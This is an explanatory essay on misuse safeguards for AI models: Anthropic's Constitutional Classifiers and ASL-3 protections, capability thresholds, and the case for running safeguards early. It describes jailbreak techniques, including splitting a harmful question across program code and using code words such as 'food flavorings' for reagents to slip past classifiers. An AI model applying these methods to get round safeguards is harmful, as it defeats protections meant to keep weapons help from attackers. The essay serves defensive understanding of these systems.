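# Running AI misuse safeguards early as practice for more dangerous models

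## Misuse safeguards and the capability levels that call for them

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or detects people who use an AI model to cause serious harm, for instance by getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models run several safeguards at once, and some have published policies that tie the strength of their safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A company can also strengthen its safeguards before it knows that a model requires it, and use the live operation partly as practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in May 2025. The lessons a company can draw from such practice depend on how the safeguards work, what triggers them and how they fail.

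### Hosted models

The core of a language model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps that file on computers it controls and never gives customers a copy. Customers use a website, an app or their own software to send requests over the internet to those computers, which send back the model's answers. The developer can therefore inspect a request before the model answers it, stop an answer halfway, keep a record of the exchange and close the customer's account.

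The developer loses all of this control once somebody else holds the weights, because that person can run the model on private hardware without the developer's filters or logs. Anthropic gave this as its reason for guarding the weights against theft when it announced its stronger protections. Developers also give up this control from the start when they release a model for anyone to download, so the safeguards below mostly do not apply to such models.

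### The path of one request

A customer with an ordinary account might ask a Claude model how to obtain and grow a dangerous virus. The type of account determines which safeguards apply. Access controls are the first of four layers in an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page. Under that plan, ordinary accounts get the standard safeguards, and Anthropic can adjust some of them for an organisation whose trustworthiness and purpose it has checked.

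The next defence is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the customer asks plainly, the model will probably refuse. But the training does not remove information about viruses from the model, so the customer may still get an answer by rewording the question.

Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the traffic to and from the main model and decide whether to block it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company built them. Anthropic first sorted uses of its models into three types: prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but are close to the threats it worries about, and clearly permissible uses. It calls this list a constitution, so it named the systems Constitutional Classifiers. It used the list to generate artificial examples of requests and answers of each type, then trained language models on them to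 block harmful exchanges and let permitted ones pass. The middle type is the hardest to classify, since a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask nearly the same thing. At first these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

One classifier reads the customer's question and another reads the model's answer. The second is useful because a customer can disguise a question, say as fiction or in code, but the answer tends to reveal the subject. In the 2024 plan, the output classifier updates a score as the model produces each new fragment of text, so the system can intervene before the answer is finished. Both classifiers use extra computing power and have to keep up with the conversation, which limits how large and thorough they can be.

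If an exchange gets past both, the customer has the information and the developer can't take it back. The remaining safeguard is offline monitoring, the analysis of stored conversations. Because nobody is waiting for the result, the developer can use slower and better systems here, within the limits set by privacy and data-retention rules. In Anthropic's plan, a cheap model scans the traffic and sends anything suspicious to a stronger model for a detailed look, and people judge the cases that need it. The plan is old enough that its example models are Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When monitoring catches a conversation, Anthropic can also train its classifiers on the trick that worked.

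As the last step, the developer can warn the customer, suspend the account or close it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry restrict what a model will do, detect violations quickly and act on them, or do both, so long as they can argue strongly that people cannot reliably get around these safeguards. For vetted customers who are exempt from its classifiers, Anthropic reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on, which is a milder step.

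Engineers call this stacking of imperfect barriers defence in depth. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, independently of each other, only one in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers do not fail independently, because an attacker looks for a single wording that defeats them all.

### Jailbreaks and why the universal kind matters most

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. It may use role-play, a false claim of authority, an odd encoding or a long combination of these. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works reliably across a class of harmful requests. In Anthropic's definition, it defeats both the model's own training and the classifiers around the model.

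Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a person without expertise could not build a weapon from one good answer. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company assumes that the work is long, demands knowledge and skill, and often goes wrong, so such a person would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks, if not months. An unreliable jailbreak would make this difficult. Suppose it gives correct answers to nine questions in ten, the project needs twenty correct answers, and the attacker can't tell which answers are wrong. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. An unreliable jailbreak is more likely to succeed at providing a single fact, but a search engine will often supply that anyway. Anthropic says its measures do not aim to block commonly available information such as the chemical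 formula of sarin, though they often do.

Anthropic tested the idea with a public challenge on an earlier set of classifiers, which it had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions, and a grader scored each answer against a list of expected details and reported the score back. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even after seven answers, the last question took at least three more hours of active work. These results support the claim, which the whole approach relies on, that partial success is much easier than universal success.

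Anthropic also reports that, in the same challenge, answers obtained by jailbreak usually held less detail than answers from a version of the model that does not refuse. On the sixth question, the jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points against 9.6. But this finding is weaker than it looks. On the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher (4.8 against 4.4), and Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score, whereas an attacker would have a reason to push for more.

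Anthropic concedes that its focus on universal jailbreaks also leaves out one kind of threat. A person might extract a good plan in one short session and carry it out over months with no further help from the model. Anthropic thinks this is less likely than sustained use and provisionally excludes it from its main analysis, but admits it isn't confident about how likely it is. Its safeguards offer less protection against threats of this kind.

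### Capability thresholds

Strong safeguards have drawbacks, and a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon does not need them. Developers therefore specify in advance a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this principle as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then stricter safeguards follow.

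Anthropic's best-known threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the 2025 version, a model reached this threshold, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Models that reached it required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which cover both deployment and security. The deployment safeguards must hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and Anthropic meets this requirement with the classifiers, monitoring and access controls described above, along with cash rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. The security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. Models below the threshold ran under ASL-2, whose deployment measures included training the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 unless it could determine that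 a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so a model could fall under ASL-3 without anyone having shown that it was dangerous.

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

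OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the full definitions of High and Critical capability. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry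 out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general statement of the goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text does not specify what safeguards would be good enough for Critical, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company does.

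### The frameworks in 2026

Both companies have since revised their policies or begun to. In March 2025 Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold alongside CBRN-3, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. This version also has two thresholds, now worded in terms of chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for "non-novel" weapons, still concerns people with basic technical training, as CBRN-3 did, but adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one covers novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few, perhaps hundreds, in the world. Anthropic promises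 to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for the lower threshold, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. For the higher one it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic moved some of its former commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will promote but does not commit to following alone. The ASL-3 protections remain binding. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the least careful ones set the pace. It has also stopped listing required controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid, and now asks what argument for safety a developer should be able to make. Anthropic still uses "ASL" as a name for the protections on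 existing models.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared another of its thresholds met, the one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expects of future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Although the threshold is not about misuse as such, Version 3.4 recommends that a developer at that level be able to argue that not even a team backed by a leading state becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model. Anthropic's own plans for that level included internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in its reward programmes combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a goal of this kind in October 2026 for its classifiers against biological weapons, using an automated system.

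On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the company's top level, and announced stronger safeguards for the release. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level in any area. The post still directs readers to the framework of April 2025, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

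### Two kinds of error

A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer sets a cut-off above which the system blocks the request. The system can mistakenly block a legitimate request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

The table below uses invented figures for 10,000 requests, ten of them harmful. The first number in each cell is for a high cut-off, and the second is for a lower, stricter one.

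| | Let through | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Correct: 9,970 → 9,890 | False positive: 20 → 100 |
| Harmful request | False negative: 4 → 1 | Correct: 6 → 9 |

Lowering the cut-off moves requests in both rows from the left column to the right, because whether a request is blocked depends only on its score. Here the developer catches three more harmful requests and blocks eighty more harmless ones. Raising the cut-off has the opposite effect. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the blocked requests are harmless at either setting (20 of 26 at the first and 100 of 109 at the second).

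To reduce both missed harmful requests and false positives, a developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and that classifier may be larger and more expensive. Anthropic warned in its 2025 safeguards report that its live system might be less robust than the results of the public challenge suggest, because the production classifiers were smaller and it aimed for fewer false positives. Some developers instead block requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin.

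The developer of a live system doesn't have the table either. It can count the requests it blocked and the ones it let through, but it doesn't know which were harmful until a person or a system slower than the classifier has reviewed them. Anthropic also uses offline monitoring to estimate how often harmful exchanges get past the classifiers and how often the classifiers block legitimate ones.

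## The argument for running safeguards before they are needed

If a developer waits to turn on its classifiers until it knows a model is dangerous, it learns how often they make mistakes when those mistakes do the most harm. Turning them on earlier avoids this, but customers then have to deal with safeguards on a model that may not need them. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

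### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Preparations started with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic judged it far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to run under ASL-2. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on test tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold soon or cross it. It therefore decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. Anthropic said it wanted to be ready to apply the protections before they might become mandatory, and to start early because it expected to revise them repeatedly.

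Before the launch, Anthropic held a trial run with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security flaws. They put the new classifiers around Sonnet 3.7 and paid outside testers to break them. Perrigo reported in TIME on launch day (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the programme had so far turned up one universal jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid the finder $25,000.

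Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. These results did not establish whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said that such evaluations take longer as models get closer to the threshold, and that it might go back to ASL-2 if the older protections were enough. Before it could launch the model under ASL-3, it had to rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level up. It also wrote that its first version of the safeguards would almost certainly have faults, which it hoped to find and fix quickly.

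Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still described significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and the company's more advanced models pose. In one trial that helps explain why, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13. That is 2.53 times the internet group's score, and Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times. Taken at face value, the margin puts the true ratio anywhere between about 2 and 3, so it could be above or below the threshold.

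Anthropic kept ASL-3 and has required it for every later model whose general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4.

### Precaution and practice

A developer can activate safeguards as a precaution, because its current model may already be dangerous, or as a rehearsal, because a later model may be. Customers see the same classifiers and blocked requests in both cases. If the current model were proven harmless, only the rehearsal would still have a purpose.

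Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 was both a precaution and practice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave Perrigo the precautionary reason, that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice build a far more destructive weapon than he could otherwise make. But he also said, "We're trying to be proactively prepared," and the two reasons in Anthropic's own account are about preparation. Its announcement added that experience of operating under ASL-3 would help to uncover "new and perhaps unexpected issues". But the offer to drop ASL-3 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold makes sense only for a precaution, because a company that cared only about practice would have kept the classifiers running.

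Some developers have applied safeguards early mainly for practice, and others mainly as a precaution. Anthropic's trial of new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 was only for practice, because the company had already decided that the model did not need them. Its release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which it declared a test of new cyber safeguards, was also close to pure practice. OpenAI, by contrast, has classified models as High mainly as a precaution.

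The two motives also conflict. If Opus 4 was over the threshold, Anthropic was learning on a dangerous model and had little time left to practise. If it was well below the threshold, Anthropic could learn at little risk, but customers were burdened by protection that nobody needed yet.

### Five premises

The argument for rehearsal rests on five claims:

1. Some of the knowledge a developer needs comes only from operating the safeguards.
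2. That knowledge still applies to later, more dangerous models.
3. It arrives before those models do.
4. Mistakes cost less while the model is less dangerous.
5. The costs imposed in the meantime do not outweigh the gain.

The best evidence that developers need to run safeguards on a live system would be a lesson that one of them missed in testing and learned after deployment. Anthropic gives two possible examples. It had planned to use offline monitoring to spot jailbreaks in real use, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results were not actionable enough. In November 2025 it stopped exempting whole large organisations from the classifiers and began to exempt only the employees who could show a need. Both lessons would have been hard to learn from a test set because it doesn't include real customers.

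Repair times are a weaker example. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak within one to ten days. It had found in a test that it could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, though putting it into service could take days more. By February 2026 repairs had taken longer than the company had hoped, which shows that the test missed something about the whole process. But the jailbreaks came from the reward programme and outside testers, and a developer can pay such people before any customers use the new system, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7.

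Developers learn some lessons even earlier, while building a safeguard. As part of the ASL-3 security measures, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. To do so, it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect intrusions. Anthropic learned this without having to block anyone's requests.

One way to test whether lessons carry over is to compare what a developer had to change from one model to the next. The basic design has lasted through several models, with Anthropic running Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026. But Anthropic had repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them cheaper to run and harder to break. It generally ran a separate reward programme before deploying a significant change, so it did not assume that old test results still held. All of these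 models also raised the same concern, that people with basic training might produce known weapons. Anthropic had not extended the classifiers to all the uses that matter for novel weapons, and it doubted that it could do so without harming useful research too much. Experience with a narrow classifier may not help much in predicting the complaints that a broad one would cause.

Testing the timing premise requires knowing when the developer learned the lesson and when the dangerous model arrived. For Opus 4, nobody knows the second date. If Opus 4 was itself over the threshold, only the laboratory research and the trial on Sonnet 3.7 came in time. The change to exemptions came six months after launch, which would be too late if a dangerous model arrived three months after launch. Anthropic's plan also allowed weeks to months for responding to attacks that expose a fundamental weakness and require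 a new kind of defence. One way faster AI development might increase risk, according to Anthropic itself, is by leaving less time to improve protections before AI becomes very capable.

The claim that mistakes do less harm early on is true only of missed harmful requests, which do less damage if the model's answers are poor. In the weapons-planning trial, every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical errors, which suggests that a missed request in 2025 would probably not have led to a working weapon. Anthropic is less sure, because it does not know how skilled a real attacker would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the trials use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. A false positive hinders a vaccine researcher just as much on a weak model as on a strong one, even though the safeguards provide less protection on the weak model.

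Running safeguards early also lets attackers practise. Anthropic noted in 2025 that most language models did not yet have safeguard classifiers, and that people who write jailbreaks would probably adapt to them over time. Defenders would adapt too, and the company did not say who would gain more. A developer could test this by tracking how many hours a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak as the classifiers age. If the hours fall even though the developer keeps repairing the classifiers, attackers are learning faster than the developer.

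Judging whether the burden of early safeguards is acceptable requires measurements of the computing and staff time they use and the users they block. Before launch, Anthropic expected moderate extra computing and false positives in only a narrow range of traffic, but these were forecasts, and a developer has an incentive to make them sound low. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not try to block every biological weapon, only the most pernicious ones, such as those that could start a pandemic. This narrower scope reduces the burden of practicing early, but the developer also learns less about blocking more widely.

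### Four ways to learn

Besides live blocking on a weaker model, a developer can prepare by testing its classifiers away from customers, running them in shadow deployment (on live traffic, recording their decisions without acting on them), or releasing the stronger model to a few chosen users.

| Method | What the developer can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Whether the classifiers stop known attacks; roughly how much computing they use | How often ordinary customers would trigger them; which attacks people will invent later |
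| Shadow deployment | How many real requests the classifiers would block; their computing cost under real load | How people respond to a block, whether by complaining, rewording or leaving |
| Live blocking on a less dangerous model | How complaints, exemptions and repairs work in practice, and how much staff time they take | How hard attackers will try when the model can help them more |
| Release to a restricted group | What the stronger model can do in skilled hands; what safeguards vetted users can work with | How often the public would meet false positives; what anonymous attackers would do |

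Offline tests can give impressive results. Before the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of them. This test covered only known techniques. A harder test used about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided into an older and a newer half. Anthropic had language models write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks then fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. This test is closer to real use, where new attacks differ from earlier ones, although all the prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise.

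As a side effect, the retraining raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. A developer learns from this that repairs can make over-refusal worse. Few customers ask only advanced biology questions, so the result doesn't show how many would notice.

Shadow deployment can provide that number because the classifier runs on the real mix of requests. It affects users only through the extra computing. But staff still have to judge which flagged requests were legitimate, and the classifier provides no protection during the test. A developer can therefore use this method only if the model is safe enough without the new classifier or already has an older one.

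Live blocking also gives staff practice in handling customer appeals, deciding on exemptions and repairing a system while it is in use. It is less informative about determined attackers. Anthropic thought that people had limited incentives to look for jailbreaks, because its classifiers covered few uses and customers with legitimate needs could ask for an exemption. So when Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since the launch, the result may have reflected strong classifiers, weak interest or both. Its reward programme had averaged more than 100 active testers a month, which suggests that there was some interest, but testers who can earn up to $45,000 may not work in the same way as a group that wants a weapon.

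Anthropic combined two of these methods in 2026. It restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model as of April, and tried the cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, which had less advanced cyber abilities. Even with both methods, a developer does not see how the public would use the dangerous model, because a restricted release limits who can use that model and live blocking is tried on a weaker one. The developer must still guess how the lessons from the two combine.

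### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows how the premises work together. The figures here are invented.

Benefit = chance the same design is needed × share of lessons that carry over × weeks saved × weekly cost of being unready

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a future dangerous model will need the same safeguard design. A full set of lessons would save the developer ten weeks of fixing faults after that model's launch, but only half of the lessons carry over. If each week of being unready does one unit of harm, the expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 4 units.

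The developer has to weigh these 4 units against the cost of operating early. A 20-week rehearsal is worthwhile if computing, staff time and lost or frustrated customers cost less than 0.2 units a week. If only a quarter of the lessons carry over, the benefit falls to 2 units and the break-even cost to 0.1 units a week. A longer rehearsal adds costs, but the most obvious faults probably appear early, so at some point more practice stops being worthwhile.

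The "weeks saved" should include only time that less burdensome methods would not have saved anyway. If lessons from shadow deployment could have saved six of the ten weeks, only the other four count toward live blocking, and its benefit falls to 1.6 units. Lessons that arrive after the dangerous model's launch save less time, or none. The formula covers only the value of practice, so for Opus 4 one would also have to add the value of the precaution itself, which is the chance that the model was dangerous multiplied by the harm the safeguards would have prevented if it was.

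The harm from each week that safeguards are not ready depends on what the developer does. If it holds the model back, it loses sales. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to hold back a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards until they were ready, and Perrigo reports the company's argument that this gave it a commercial reason to finish them in time. If the developer instead releases the model with weak safeguards, most of the harm falls on the public as added risk, so a developer that counts only its own losses would rehearse too little.

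### Open-weight models

This argument assumes that an attacker needs the hosted model. If an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, becomes as capable a few months later, a patient attacker can wait and use that instead.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattack ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the leading closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. AISI warns that these results do not predict when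 open-weight models will match the large jumps in ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports similar figures. Its *Open-weight models* gives a delay of six to seven months on cyber abilities in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. On its index of general ability, it found an average delay of four months since January 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. So AISI's cyber results suggest that the gap is closing, while Epoch AI's general index suggests that it is not. Neither organisation's figures measure the delay for biological weapons, the danger for which Anthropic activated ASL-3, and AISI says that its cyber results can't be used to infer other abilities.

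Safeguards on a hosted model protect much less if open-weight models catch up within four months. If a hosted model stays in service for a year and an open-weight model matches it after 17 weeks, the safeguards keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only about a third of that year. After that, they mainly stop people who do not know about the open-weight model or cannot run it.

The value of practice falls less as the delay shortens, because the weeks that practice saves come soon after launch. In the illustration, a developer that releases the dangerous model without practice is unready for the first ten weeks. If it has already learned half of the lessons, it is unready for only the first five, so practice saves weeks six to ten. Those weeks all fall within a 17-week delay, so the benefit stays at 4 units. If the delay were only five weeks, however, attackers could switch to the open-weight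 model before practice had saved any time, and the benefit would be zero. Between five and 17 weeks, a shorter delay makes speed more important, since a developer that spends ten weeks on repairs has lost most of even a 17-week window. As long as closed models keep their lead, each new top model also gives the developer another window in which to use what it learned.

Little of this practice helps once a model's weights are public. Developers can still train the model to refuse, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI got past the occasional refusals of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro just by asking again. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 red-teaming tests if its weights were released.

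AISI treats the delay as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare, using the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A developer that has already practised vetting users and handling exemptions can give those defenders access sooner while still blocking everyone else. With a delay of four to seven months, saving a few weeks on vetting would give defenders noticeably more time.

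## Computing cost and delay

Running classifiers on every request takes extra computation, whether or not the model is dangerous. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic lowered its estimate of that extra computation from about a quarter of what the main model uses to about one percent. Most of the reduction seems to have come from something other than running the classifiers on customers' requests, so it probably isn't good evidence for the value of rehearsal.

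### Where the cost and the delay come from

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and does a large amount of arithmetic for each one. Anthropic's classifiers are also language models, so they repeat much of this work on the same text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking everything with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost. Smaller classifiers need less computation but are easier to fool. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that the larger ones were more robust.

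In 1,000 exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled from Claude.ai, the customer's input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600, so a classifier that reads the input handles 97 percent of the tokens. This takes a lot of computation, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a small classifier can read the request at the same time as the main model, so the answer starts no later.

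Checking the answer is harder because chat products show it as the model writes it, so the classifier has to keep pace. Products do this because, if the developer checked the whole text first, the customer would look at an empty screen for 12 seconds while the model wrote an average answer, at an illustrative speed of 50 tokens a second. A separate classifier still adds at least the time it needs to process the newest piece of text.

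A small classifier runs quickly. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a current Nvidia chip, the B300, and measured 2.15 milliseconds per token for a single user. They are designing a rival chip, which gives them a reason to make Nvidia's look slow, and they timed the model writing text, not classifying it. The figure is still good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate.

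A classifier that checks an answer as it is being written must also predict from the partial text whether the whole will turn out harmful. When it stops an answer, the text already on the screen stays there. In a test by Sharma and colleagues on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 117 too late. Scoring every token also gives the classifier hundreds of chances per answer to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to end the answer. Anthropic's later systems reduce this problem by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens.

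Offline monitoring does not delay responses, because it analyses finished conversations. Measurements on a B300 chip suggest that it can also be cheaper. When sixteen users shared the chip, the energy used per token fell from 994 to 347 millijoules, but each user waited about three times as long. A live classifier can achieve only part of this saving before customers notice the delay, while an overnight analysis can achieve all of it. The developer can also analyse only a sample of conversations. Most of the remaining cost is paying people to review what the monitor flags.

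### Anthropic's systems from 2025 to 2026

The earliest version in the published record was too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and outside testers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. With better training data and new cut-offs, the team cut the refusal rate for the same set of rules to about 1.7 percent.

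The figures usually quoted from January 2025 are for another version, which covered only chemical weapons. In that version, two classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team tested the system with thousands of synthetic jailbreaks that combined known tricks with some new ones. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 86 percent of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

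Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points when the team ran the classifiers over 5,000 stored conversations from real users. Descriptions of this result often mention "production traffic", but the test blocked nobody. The 23.7 percent figure for extra computation is also an estimate, based on average token counts and Anthropic's list prices. It assumes an efficient setup and compares the cost of the classifiers with the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them.

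*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that testers got around the 2025 system, which used separate classifiers for the input and the answer, with a smaller model for the answer. They could split a harmful question across harmless-looking text, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that was not given the request.

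Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to beat but used 50% more computing power. The company then added a smaller language model in front of it to screen all traffic, and later replaced that smaller model with a probe, which reuses the main model's calculations.

| System | Design | Classifier computation (2025 system = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
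|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | Separate classifiers for input and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage system | Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| January 2026 system | Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. The classifiers would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, but they ran without blocking any. Anthropic's summary calls this month "deployment", which could lead readers to think the new system blocked customers. To compare the systems, Anthropic used refusal rates from the first week on production traffic.

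The 3.5 in the last row of the computation column means that the new classifiers need 3.5 percent as much computation as the old classifiers. Anthropic estimates that they add roughly 1 percent to the main model's computation, assuming they guard Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are compatible because 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent would be 0.8 percent, although this calculation mixes systems that guarded different models.

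Anthropic's headline figure for refusals, an 87 percent drop, has a weaker basis. It compares the 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percentage points of January 2025, but the earlier figure was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured on stored conversations and using rules that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the 2025 system in the table, refusals fell by about a third. The two systems in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one, so the last step reduced computation but slightly increased refusals.

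### The two-stage design

The January 2026 system handles an exchange as follows:

1. As the main model reads the request and writes its answer, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by weights it learned in training and adds up the results, which gives a running score for how harmful the exchange looks.
2. If the score stays below a cut-off, no further check takes place. This was the outcome for about 94.5 percent of traffic in the shadow deployment.
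3. If the score crosses the cut-off, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55 percent on the probe and 45 percent on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 reach the separate classifier and about 50 end in a refusal. Most of the probe's flags can be wrong without much harm, because a false alarm at that stage uses some computation and perhaps causes a short delay, but the customer still gets an answer.

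The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe that reads all of its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the formula for the cost of such a system:

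Total cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

Suppose the probe uses 0.1 percent as much computation as the main model, and the classifier uses 20 percent as much. These values are illustrative, and the true ones depend on details that Anthropic keeps confidential. With 5.5 percent of traffic escalated to the classifier, the two together use 0.1 + 0.055 × 20 = 1.2 percent. Running the classifier alone on all traffic would use 20 percent.

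The same formula shows why Anthropic replaced the small language model that previously did the screening. That model cost about a third as much as the classifier behind it, or 6.7 percent on the illustrative scale, and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. The total is 6.7 + 0.1 × 20 = 8.7 percent. Screening accounts for 77 percent of that total, the same proportion Anthropic reports for the real system, so escalating less traffic would hardly have helped. With a probe doing the screening, the share escalated matters much more. If it doubled to 11 percent, the total would nearly double too, to 2.3 percent.

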